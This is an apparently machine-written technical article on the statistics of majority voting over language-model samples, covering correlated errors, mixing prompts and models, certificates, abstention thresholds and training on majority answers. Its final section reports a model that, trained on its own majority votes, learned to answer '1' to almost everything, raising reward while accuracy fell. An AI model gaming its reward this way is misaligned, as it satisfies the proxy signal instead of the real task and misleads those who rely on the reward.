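Adding votes until accuracy is close to its limit may not produce the most accurate vote, because a smaller vote may be more accurate than the limit. It is safer for a developer to measure accuracy on labelled questions at different numbers of votes, then choose the smallest number beyond which the gains don't justify the extra computation. Finding the exact peak rarely matters. In Liu's example, five votes are more accurate than three by 0.003, or about one question in 300, but require two-thirds more computation.

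A few dozen votes often give most of the available gain in accuracy, consistent with Bay and Yearick's finding that votes tend to settle within that range. If accuracy is still rising at the largest number of votes tested, the labelled samples can't show how far it will rise or whether it will start to fall. The only general way to find out is to draw more samples per question.

Using the same number of votes for every question is also a compromise between misleading questions and the rest. To measure how much accuracy this loses, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* used the answer key to pick the best number of votes, from 1 to 64, for each question. Accuracy reached 48.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 44.0% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 36.9% and 31.3% when every question got 64 votes. The accuracies from picking the best number are somewhat too high, because the same samples were used to pick the number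 and to measure accuracy. After a correction, the likely gain over a single vote was 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama, still several times the gain from using 64 votes on every question.

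## Varying the prompt or the model between votes

If a model's most probable answer to a prompt is wrong, drawing more samples from that prompt makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. One possible remedy is to change something between votes, such as the wording of the question or the model. The votes then have less in common, which might restore Condorcet's guarantee.

### A fresh phrasing for each vote

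Suppose the software picks a phrasing at random before every vote, independently of its earlier picks. Each vote then depends only on its own phrasing and its own stream of random numbers, so votes on a fixed question are independent, just as they were with a single prompt. Their accuracy is different, though. If θ(z) is the accuracy under phrasing z, each vote is right with probability

**θ̄ = E[θ(z)]**

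where E is the average over phrasings. On a two-answer question, a large vote is almost certainly right if θ̄ is above 1/2 and almost certainly wrong if it is below.

If the software instead picks one phrasing and uses it for every vote, the majority over many votes is right when that phrasing has θ above 1/2. The result then depends on how many phrasings have θ above 1/2, rather than on the average θ, as it does when each vote uses a fresh phrasing.

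If three equally likely phrasings have θ = 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, their average is 0.6, so a large vote that picks a phrasing at random for each sample is almost always right. A large vote that uses one randomly picked phrasing throughout is right two times in three, because θ is above 0.5 for two of the three. If the values are instead 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1, the vote with one phrasing is still right two times in three, but the average is 0.4, so the vote that picks a phrasing for each sample is almost always wrong.

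| Votes | 0.9, 0.7, 0.2: one phrasing | 0.9, 0.7, 0.2: fresh phrasings | 0.55, 0.55, 0.1: one phrasing | 0.55, 0.55, 0.1: fresh phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 101 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| No limit | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

Using one randomly chosen phrasing for every vote gives the votes a correlation of 0.36 in the first example and 0.19 in the second. Drawing a new phrasing for each vote removes the correlation in both examples, which makes the majority vote more accurate in one and less accurate in the other. The arithmetic is the same as for shared and separate plans.

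Varying the phrasing between votes can't hurt a large vote if the right answer is the most probable one under every phrasing, because it then has the highest average probability too. With two possible answers, varying the phrasing can't help if θ is below 1/2 under every phrasing. With more than two, it can help even if a wrong answer is the most probable one under every phrasing. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.4 under each of three phrasings, and the other 0.6 goes to a different wrong answer each time. A large vote that uses only one of these phrasings will pick a wrong answer. If the votes are split evenly among the three, each wrong answer has an average probability of only 0.2, so the right answer wins.

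*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) makes the same point about varied prompts in general, contrasting voting with a procedure in which a verifier picks the best of N replies. A verifier can pick a right answer that appears only once, so variety helps as long as some prompts sometimes work. Voting succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one, and spreading the samples over more prompts may make it less common.

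Experiments with reworded questions have gone both ways. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, had a model write three interpretations of each yes-or-no question and took a majority vote over the answers. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, GPT-4 was right on 68.5% of the original questions and 77% to 79% of the reworded ones, and the vote reached 81.8%. On BoolQ, a set of general factual questions, it was right on 80.4% of the originals, and the vote over rewordings managed only 77.9%. Llama 2 got between 8% and 15% on the reworded medical questions, and its vote fell to 4.7%. (Many of its replies contained no clear yes or no, which counted as wrong.)

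Rosales and Miret conclude that varying the interpretation works better than varying the model. But they compare each vote with its best single member, and rewording lowered GPT-4's accuracy on BoolQ before any vote took place. Their prompt for the reworded questions also asked for relevant facts, so more than the wording changed.

Classifiers that use different prompts can also share most of their errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* reports that in the city council tool described earlier, whose three classifiers give one model different inputs, only 24% to 30% of each classifier's errors were made by that classifier alone.

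### Verdicts that depend on the rest of the batch

A prompt can vary unintentionally. To save money, people often have a model judge many items in one prompt, so every item's prompt includes the others. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how much this affects the verdicts. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 items on each of three tasks: flagging harmful comments, grading short student answers and rating reviews. Each model judged every item alone and in batches of 25, using three different random divisions of the items into batches.

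On harmful comments and student answers, dividing the items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions. Renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4%. One correct student answer passed when graded alone and in one random batch, but got partial credit in two others. On the easier task of rating reviews, 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed. For four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, 6% to 15% of decisions changed on the two harder tasks.

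The models decoded greedily, so θ for an item in a fixed batch is close to 0 or 1, and repeating the query adds almost no information. Drawing a new batch for every vote gives θ̄ a value in between. The majority over many batches then converges to the verdict that most batches produce, which may be wrong and may differ from the model's verdict when it sees the item alone.

Xie and Alanwar tested this with fifteen random batches per item. The verdict from a single batch differed from the verdict on the item judged alone in 16.0% of cases, averaged over models and the two harder tasks. The majority verdict of the fifteen batches differed in 12.6%. Voting removed the disagreement that varies from batch to batch, which was only about a fifth of the total. The rest is a consistent difference between judging an item in a batch and judging it alone.

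That difference isn't always an error. On items where the fifteen-batch majority and the lone verdict disagreed, the majority matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. So the experiment is good evidence that redrawing the context changes the answer a vote converges to, but weak evidence on whether the new answer is better.

They also redrew only part of the context, by shuffling the items within each batch. After a majority vote over nine orders, two different batches still disagreed 52% to 60% as often as they had with one order each. Shuffling can't change which items are in a batch, so the votes on an item still shared the same neighbours.

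### What a correlation between two models measures

Votes from different models also have less in common than samples from one model. On a fixed question, separately drawn votes are independent whichever models they come from, though their accuracies may differ. If the software picks a model at random for each vote, a large vote converges to the answer with the highest average probability across the models, as it does with phrasings of the prompt. Sampling from one randomly chosen model is equivalent to sampling from the average of the models' distributions, and *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* uses this equivalence to combine models with less computation.

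The correlation ρ among one model's samples comes from the variance of its θ over the questions. For models A and B, the covariance between two votes is instead the covariance of θ_A and θ_B. If r is the correlation between θ_A and θ_B over the questions, the correlation between their votes is

**r · √(ρ_A · ρ_B)**

ρ_A and ρ_B measure how much each model's accuracy varies across questions, while r indicates whether the same questions are hard for both. Estimating r requires samples from both models.

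Suppose model A has θ = 0.9 on half of a set of two-answer questions and 0.4 on the rest. Its average accuracy is 0.65 and its limit accuracy is 0.5. If model B has θ = 0.4 on the first half and 0.9 on the rest, r is −1, and an equal mixture of the two models is right with probability 0.65 on every question, so its limit accuracy is 1. If B instead has the same θ as A on every question, r is 1 and mixing them changes nothing.

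### Nine judges from seven families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether current models have different enough weaknesses. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave one vote per item at temperature 0. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled, and counted the most common human label as correct.

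The panel's vote was right on 72.0% of the items. If the judges had erred independently, it would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes.

The 94% prediction assumes that the models' votes are independent given an item's correct label and which of three difficulty levels it has. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, so the 22-point gap shows that the models fail on the same items far more than human disagreement would suggest. The gap doesn't show that the votes are dependent once the item is fixed, and at temperature 0 there is hardly any randomness left in the votes on a fixed item.

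Some of the "errors" may be defensible answers to items on which people were split. This can't fully explain the low effective number, which rose only to 2.7 on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8% on the main task, practically the same as the panel of nine. The best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points on a second set of sentence pairs and by 2.5 on a third task. But finding the best judge requires labelled items. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main task, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random.

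Changing the prompt for all nine judges made little difference. The panel scored 72.5% with a reworded prompt and 72.9% with the answer options in reverse order. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered its score to 69.2% and raised the average correlation to 0.46. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on other labelled items gave a score of 72.2%.

Choosing models from different developers also didn't help much. The average correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60.

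### The error that remains with unlimited voters

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, estimate what would happen with a hundred different models, which a panel of nine can't show. They use 174,384 votes by 28 models, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models approved or rejected items in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking maths solutions, reviewing code and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Each model voted on every item once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7.

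Li and Hai assume that each vote depends on a normally distributed hidden score, and that the model approves an item if the score is on one side of a cut-off. They measure the correlation between hidden scores separately for good and bad items. This latent correlation is higher than the correlation between the votes themselves. For voters who are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between votes.

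The latent correlation between repeated samples from one model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Between open models from different families, it averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Mixing families therefore removes some of the dependence between votes on randomly drawn items, but a lot remains. After controlling for the models' ability and the task, the researchers found no clear extra correlation between models from the same family.

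If every voter has accuracy p and every pair has latent correlation λ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

**Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √λ)**

as voters are added, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same kind of floor for correlated models. The table applies the formula to voters who are each wrong 20% of the time. The top and bottom rows roughly span the middle 90% of the correlations that Li and Hai measured between open models from different families.

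| Latent correlation | Error rate with unlimited voters | Share of a single voter's error that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 4.3% | 21% |
| 0.60 | 13.9% | 69% |
| 0.85 | 18.1% | 90% |

These percentages are extrapolations that assume identical accuracies, identical correlations and a normal distribution. A distribution with a different shape could give a very different limit, as question sets A and B did for one model. However, a version of the approach that gave each model its own accuracy and each pair its own correlation predicted the losses of real committees on new items much better than a calculation that assumed independence.

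Mixing the strongest models may also help less. For the eight that Li and Hai accessed through developers' and other online services, the average latent correlation on bad items was 0.90 in claim checking and 0.78 in the task with misconceptions when the models gave one-word verdicts with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the figures were 0.84 and 0.76, but both changes were within the margin of error.

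### Pooling many samples from several models

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put yes-or-no questions to five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. They sampled each model 25 times per question and pooled the 125 votes. The questions covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training. Neither the plain majority nor any of four more elaborate rules was consistently more accurate than a single sample.

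This result is limited by the size of the test sets. Three had 100 questions and the fourth had 35, so they could miss a modest benefit. On the factual questions, for example, voting over GPT-OSS-20B's own samples raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%, with a 95% interval of 72% to 88%. Voting left the larger GPT-OSS-120B at 80%.

The 35 expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers screened out questions that leading models of the time could answer. Single samples from the five models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, so pooling their answers unsurprisingly failed.

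A control experiment tested whether models agree only because they have learned the same facts. The researchers showed several models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D after each one. No choice was correct, yet some pairs chose the same letter more often than chance, with agreement scores of up to 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Shared knowledge can't explain this, so models must also share response habits.

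### When a mixture beats its best member

Several other tests found little or no gain over the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best of them was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually picked the same wrong option. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries beat the best single judge by 0.06 points. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* found that letting a second model overrule a weaker model's vote could help, but showed no advantage over using the stronger model alone.

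Mixing models makes answers less uniform. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared teams built from one small model with teams that mixed three model families. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, mixing raised the ceiling on the effective number of different opinions from about 1.2 to 1.9. This number measures variety, so it can't be used by itself to tell which answer wins the vote.

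The clearest success comes from Komiyama and colleagues, who prove that always using the most accurate model is best for a single vote, but that a mixture can do better with many votes. On AIME 2025, mixing GPT-OSS-20B with the weaker Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 raised accuracy in the limit of many votes from 90.0% to 93.3%, a gain of one problem in 30. A weaker model can make the majority correct on such a problem if it favours the right answer strongly enough to outweigh the better model's preference for a wrong one.

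The accuracy of a mixture depends on its proportions. If one model always answers a question correctly and the other always gives the same wrong answer, the majority vote becomes wrong once the second model supplies more than half of the votes. Komiyama and colleagues choose the proportions that maximize the number of correct answers, which requires an answer key.

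## What agreement shows without an answer key

A developer with an answer key can estimate θ, but someone who asks a model the same question 20 times sees only how the replies divide, say 17 to 3. That split alone doesn't show whether the leading answer is right, because on a question with two answers, a model that is right 85% of the time and a model that is wrong 85% of the time produce 17-to-3 votes equally often.

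### The same splits from θ and 1−θ

Suppose n votes divide into a on one side and b on the other, with a larger than b. Either the larger side is right, which has probability C(n, a) · θ^a · (1−θ)^b, or the smaller side is right, which has probability C(n, b) · θ^b · (1−θ)^a. The counting factors C(n, a) and C(n, b) are equal, so

**P(split of a to b) = C(n, a) · [θ^a (1−θ)^b + θ^b (1−θ)^a]**

Replacing θ with 1−θ swaps the two terms in the brackets and leaves their sum unchanged. The probability of a tie is also unchanged, because it depends only on θ(1−θ). Accuracies θ and 1−θ therefore give every split the same probability, for any number of votes.

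Reading the answers doesn't help, because the votes show how often the model says "yes" but not whether "yes" is correct.

Sasahara and colleagues call a split "side-blind" for this reason. With 20 votes, at least two fall on each side about 61% of the time whether θ is 0.9 or 0.1, but the majority is almost always right in the first case and almost always wrong in the second. The argument applies to each question separately, so we could replace θ with 1−θ on any of a benchmark's questions without changing the pattern of agreement.

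Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, defines a model's self-consistency error on a yes-or-no prompt as the probability that a new reply disagrees with the modal answer. This is the smaller of θ and 1−θ, so estimating it doesn't require an answer key. If the error averages 0.1 over a set of questions, the average accuracy s of a single sample could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Disagreement therefore limits how high accuracy can be, but agreement doesn't guarantee that accuracy is high. For example, Zhang and Martinez's small and large Gemma judges were equally consistent but differed widely in accuracy.

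Measuring self-consistency requires repeated calls on the same prompt, so that the replies can be compared. Nowak's bound on the squared error suggests keeping the number of prompts and the number of calls per prompt roughly similar. For 10,000 calls, that is about 63 prompts with 160 calls each.

With more than two possible answers, the votes estimate the model's probability of giving each answer. Any of those answers could be right, or the right answer might be one the model never gives.

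### What can break the tie

An assumption from outside the votes can break the tie. If θ is above 1/2 on every question, the modal answer is always right, but this is the assumption most in doubt. Under the weaker assumption of tendency to competence, the leading answer is right on at least half of the questions that produce a given split, which is a much weaker guarantee than most people would infer from a vote of 17 to 3.

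A labelled sample gives more information than agreement alone. Suppose the leading answer was right on all 100 labelled questions where at least nine of ten votes agreed. A developer can then be 95% confident that the leading answer is wrong on less than 3% of questions with that much agreement, provided the new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so an error rate measured on easy questions could be far too low for hard ones.

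### Inference from the margin

If we know that a model has the same accuracy p on every question, with p above 1/2, we can work out how likely the leading answer is to be right. The first term in the brackets above belongs to a right majority and the second to a wrong one. Their ratio is (p/(1−p))^(a−b), so for a margin of d = a − b votes,

**P(leading answer is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^d)**

Sasahara and colleagues give the example of 14 votes that split 8 to 6, with p = 0.7. The margin is 2, and (0.3/0.7)² is 0.184, so the leading answer is right with probability 1/1.184 = 0.845. Before anyone counts the votes, the probability that the majority will be right is 0.938, so the narrow margin is a good reason to be less confident.

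Some disagreement is normal even when voting works well. At an accuracy of p = 0.7, at least two of the 14 votes fall on each side 95% of the time. As votes are added, the probability of such a split and the probability of a correct majority both approach 1, but Sasahara and colleagues show that the split eventually becomes more likely for any accuracy between 0.5 and 0.8.

The formula depends only on the margin, so votes of 2 to 0 and 51 to 49 also give 0.845. But a 51 to 49 vote should make us doubt the assumption about p. A model with p = 0.7 would typically split 100 votes about 70 to 30, and it would produce a split as close as 51 to 49 less than once in 10,000 tries.

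We also need to adjust the result if we know that one answer is more common than the other. Suppose only 10% of the claims that a model checks are true, and the model is right 70% of the time on both true and false claims. A vote of 8 to 6 for "true" gives odds of 5.4 to 1 in favour, but the odds before the vote were 9 to 1 against, so the probability that the claim is true is 0.38.

### How a mixture of questions weakens the inference

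We may know a model's average accuracy but not its accuracy on a given question. Question set B has θ = 0.85 on 80% of the questions and 0.35 on the other 20%, for an average of 0.75. The table compares set B with a set where θ is 0.75 on every question, using ten votes per question.

| Split | Leading answer right, θ = 0.75 throughout | Leading answer right, set B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 90% | 49% |
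| 8 to 2 | 99.86% | 86% |
| 9 to 1 | 99.98% | 95% |
| 10 to 0 | 99.998% | 98% |

To get the figures for set B, we add up the ways each split can arise. A right answer leads 9 to 1 with a probability proportional to

0.8 × 0.85⁹ × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.35⁹ × 0.65 = 0.02780

and a wrong answer does so with a probability proportional to

0.8 × 0.15⁹ × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.65⁹ × 0.35 = 0.00145

The leading answer is therefore right with probability 0.02780/0.02925 = 0.95. Nearly all the wrong majorities come from the misleading questions. The formula for fixed accuracy gives an error rate of one in about 6,600 for 9-to-1 votes, but the true rate is one in 20.

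More votes can make the error of the formula for fixed accuracy even larger. If 100 votes on a question from set B split 65 to 35, the leading answer is almost certainly wrong, because a 65% share is typical of the misleading questions and very unlikely on the others. Yet the formula gives a probability close to 1 that it is right.

That inference works only because we know the two values of θ. In general, suppose a share v of a very large number of votes agrees, and write f(θ) for how common each accuracy is among the questions. The leading answer is then right with probability

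**f(v) / (f(v) + f(1−v))**

We can learn the sum f(v) + f(1−v), which is how common that level of agreement is, from votes without labels, but not how much each term contributes. If the misleading questions in set B had θ = 0.15 instead of 0.35, the probability that the majority is right would stay at 80% even after a unanimous vote, however many votes we took.

### Certificates for the modal answer

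A large enough vote can at least identify the model's modal answer with near certainty. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) defines a statistical certificate as an upper bound on the probability that the leading answer in the vote is not the modal one.

A valid certificate has to allow for people who watch the count and stop when the lead looks large. If two answers are equally likely, their counts drift apart by chance, and someone who applies an ordinary 5% significance test after every vote will sooner or later declare a winner. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's stopping rule keeps the chance of a false result below a chosen level ε however often one checks. It stops when the leader is significantly ahead of the runner-up and also of all the remaining answers combined. If the top two answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the rule needs roughly

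**2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² · ln(1/ε)**

votes. At ε = 0.05, that is about 120 votes for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and about 12,000 for 0.41 and 0.39.

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, developed a certificate for an answer that the user picks before sampling. It works like a series of bets in which a gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes a fraction λ of the current total on each vote. The total grows by a factor of 1+λ if the vote is for the chosen answer, shrinks by a factor of 1−λ if it is for a rival, and otherwise stays the same. If the rival is at least as probable as the chosen answer, the bets don't favour the gambler, so the chance of ever reaching 60 units is at most 1/60. Reaching 60 is therefore strong evidence that the chosen answer is more probable. With λ = 0.5, a vote of 11 to 0 takes the total to 86 units, but 9 to 1 takes it only to 19.

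For an overall error level of 5%, this comparison uses a third of the allowed error. The other two thirds cover the risk that an unseen answer is more probable than the chosen one. After 100 votes, for example, the method limits the probability of any unseen answer to about 6.6%.

In a simulation designed to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified the modal answer within 512 votes in 93% of runs. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's rule did so in at most 0.2%, even with 2,048 votes, because it also requires the leading answer to beat the remaining answers combined. On a benchmark of emergency-room decisions, CITE certified the modal answer of Qwen3-30B at least 98% of the time, after about 12 votes on average.

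None of this certifies that the answer is correct, as Ota and colleagues state. In their analysis of training labels, Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error in a vote between two answers: the modal answer may be wrong, or the sampled majority may differ from the modal answer. A certificate limits only the probability of the second. If that probability is at most 5%, the sampled majority matches the modal answer at least 95% of the time, whether or not the modal answer is right.

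A certificate can take fewer votes for a wrong answer than for a correct one. By the formula above, a two-answer question needs about 7 votes when θ = 0.05 and about 150 when θ = 0.6.

### Abstaining when agreement is low

Another approach is to answer only when enough votes agree. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, set a threshold of k matching votes out of n and measure three things:

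- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the system answers correctly.
- **Yield** is the share of questions that it answers at all.
- **Trust** is the share of its answers that are correct.

Raising the threshold provably never increases accuracy or yield, since it only removes answers. Trust may go up or down. It goes up if the removed answers are wrong more often than those that remain.

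In one experiment, fifty copies of Llama3-70B answered multiplication problems without showing their work, and trust rose from 0.61 to 0.88 as the threshold became stricter. In another, a smaller Llama model extracted findings from 500 notes on heart patients. For the severity of mitral regurgitation (a leaking heart valve), trust rose from 0.70 to 0.93, while plain voting raised accuracy only from 0.70 to 0.74. A hospital that can pass the unanswered cases to a doctor might find this very useful.

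The gain depends on wrong answers being less consistent than right ones. The table compares set B with a variant whose misleading questions have θ = 0.05 instead of 0.35, using nine votes per question in both.

| Votes required | Set B: yield | Set B: trust | Variant: yield | Variant: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 80% |
| 7 of 9 | 76% | 91% | 89% | 78% |
| 9 of 9 | 19% | 98% | 31% | 60% |

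On set B, a stricter threshold mostly removes the misleading questions, where the votes tend to be divided. On the variant, the model is more consistent when it is wrong than when it is right, so the threshold removes more right answers than wrong ones. Without an answer key, the two sets look similar except that the variant has a higher yield, which would seem to be an advantage.

Some evidence suggests that real errors are often inconsistent. On MATH-500, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that models' answers were generally less concentrated on the harder problems. In the clinical and arithmetic tests, which had answer keys, agreement went with accuracy. Neither result guarantees that agreement will go with accuracy on a new kind of question. Drawing more votes can't guarantee it either, because a rule that requires a fixed share of the votes will eventually accept any wrong answer whose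 probability exceeds that share.

### A jury theorem for voters who abstain

In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) proves a jury theorem for voters who choose between two answers, differ in accuracy, and each decide whether to abstain.

1. Each voter has a fixed probability pᵢ of being right on a random task, but doesn't know it.
2. The voters first work through a series of practice tasks and learn after each one whether they were right.
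3. From this record, each voter calculates the probability that pᵢ is above 1/2. A voter who starts with no opinion about pᵢ and gets three tasks right and two wrong arrives at 0.66.
4. On the final task, only the voters for whom this probability exceeds a threshold cast a vote.

The theorem assumes that the voters' private judgments are independent given the correct answers. If their average competence stays above 1/2 by a fixed margin, and every voter with pᵢ of at least 1/2 has at least some fixed chance of passing the threshold, the probability of a correct majority converges to 1 as the group grows. (These conditions are enough if all voters face the same test. If weak voters faced a lenient one and strong voters a severe one, a group could meet both conditions and still usually be wrong.)

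Karge also gives a bound for finite groups. Write Dᵢ for the probability that voter i votes and T for the total number of rounds. The majority is right with probability at least

**1 − exp(−(Σ(2pᵢ−1)Dᵢ)² / (2Σ((T−1)(2pᵢ−1)² + 4)))**

In Karge's simulations, half the voters have pᵢ = 0.75 and half have 0.35, with 19 practice tasks and a threshold of 0.5. About 99% of the stronger voters and 9% of the weaker ones pass, which raises the average accuracy of the votes from 0.55 to 0.72. Groups in which the voters who failed abstained were right more often than groups in which everyone voted. Very strict thresholds made the result worse, because they excluded many of the good voters too.

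Karge suggests applying the framework to different reasoning paths from a single model, but the theorem gives little support for this. Samples from one model all have the same average accuracy s, so there are no weaker voters to remove. The independence premise also fails on a randomly drawn question, because all the samples answer the same question. A voter in Karge's model decides whether to vote before seeing the final task, using only its record from practice rounds. That record can show that a model is usually right, but not that the next question is misleading. The practice rounds also require an answer key.

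### Training on the majority answer

Training a model on its own majority answers, as in TTRL, rewards the most common answer even when it is wrong, which makes the error more common. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up answering "1" to almost every question. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose answer was 1. Wrong labels don't always do this much damage. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in five models that the effects of wrong labels on different questions largely cancelled out, leaving the combined update pointing in nearly the same direction as one based on the true answers. Training on true answers still produced higher majority accuracy, and errors that follow a shared pattern, such as a habit of answering "1", don't cancel. *What If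 Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the majority answer only when the votes are concentrated and the lead is clear. This avoids training on scattered guesses, but a model that nearly always gives the same wrong answer would still be rewarded for it.
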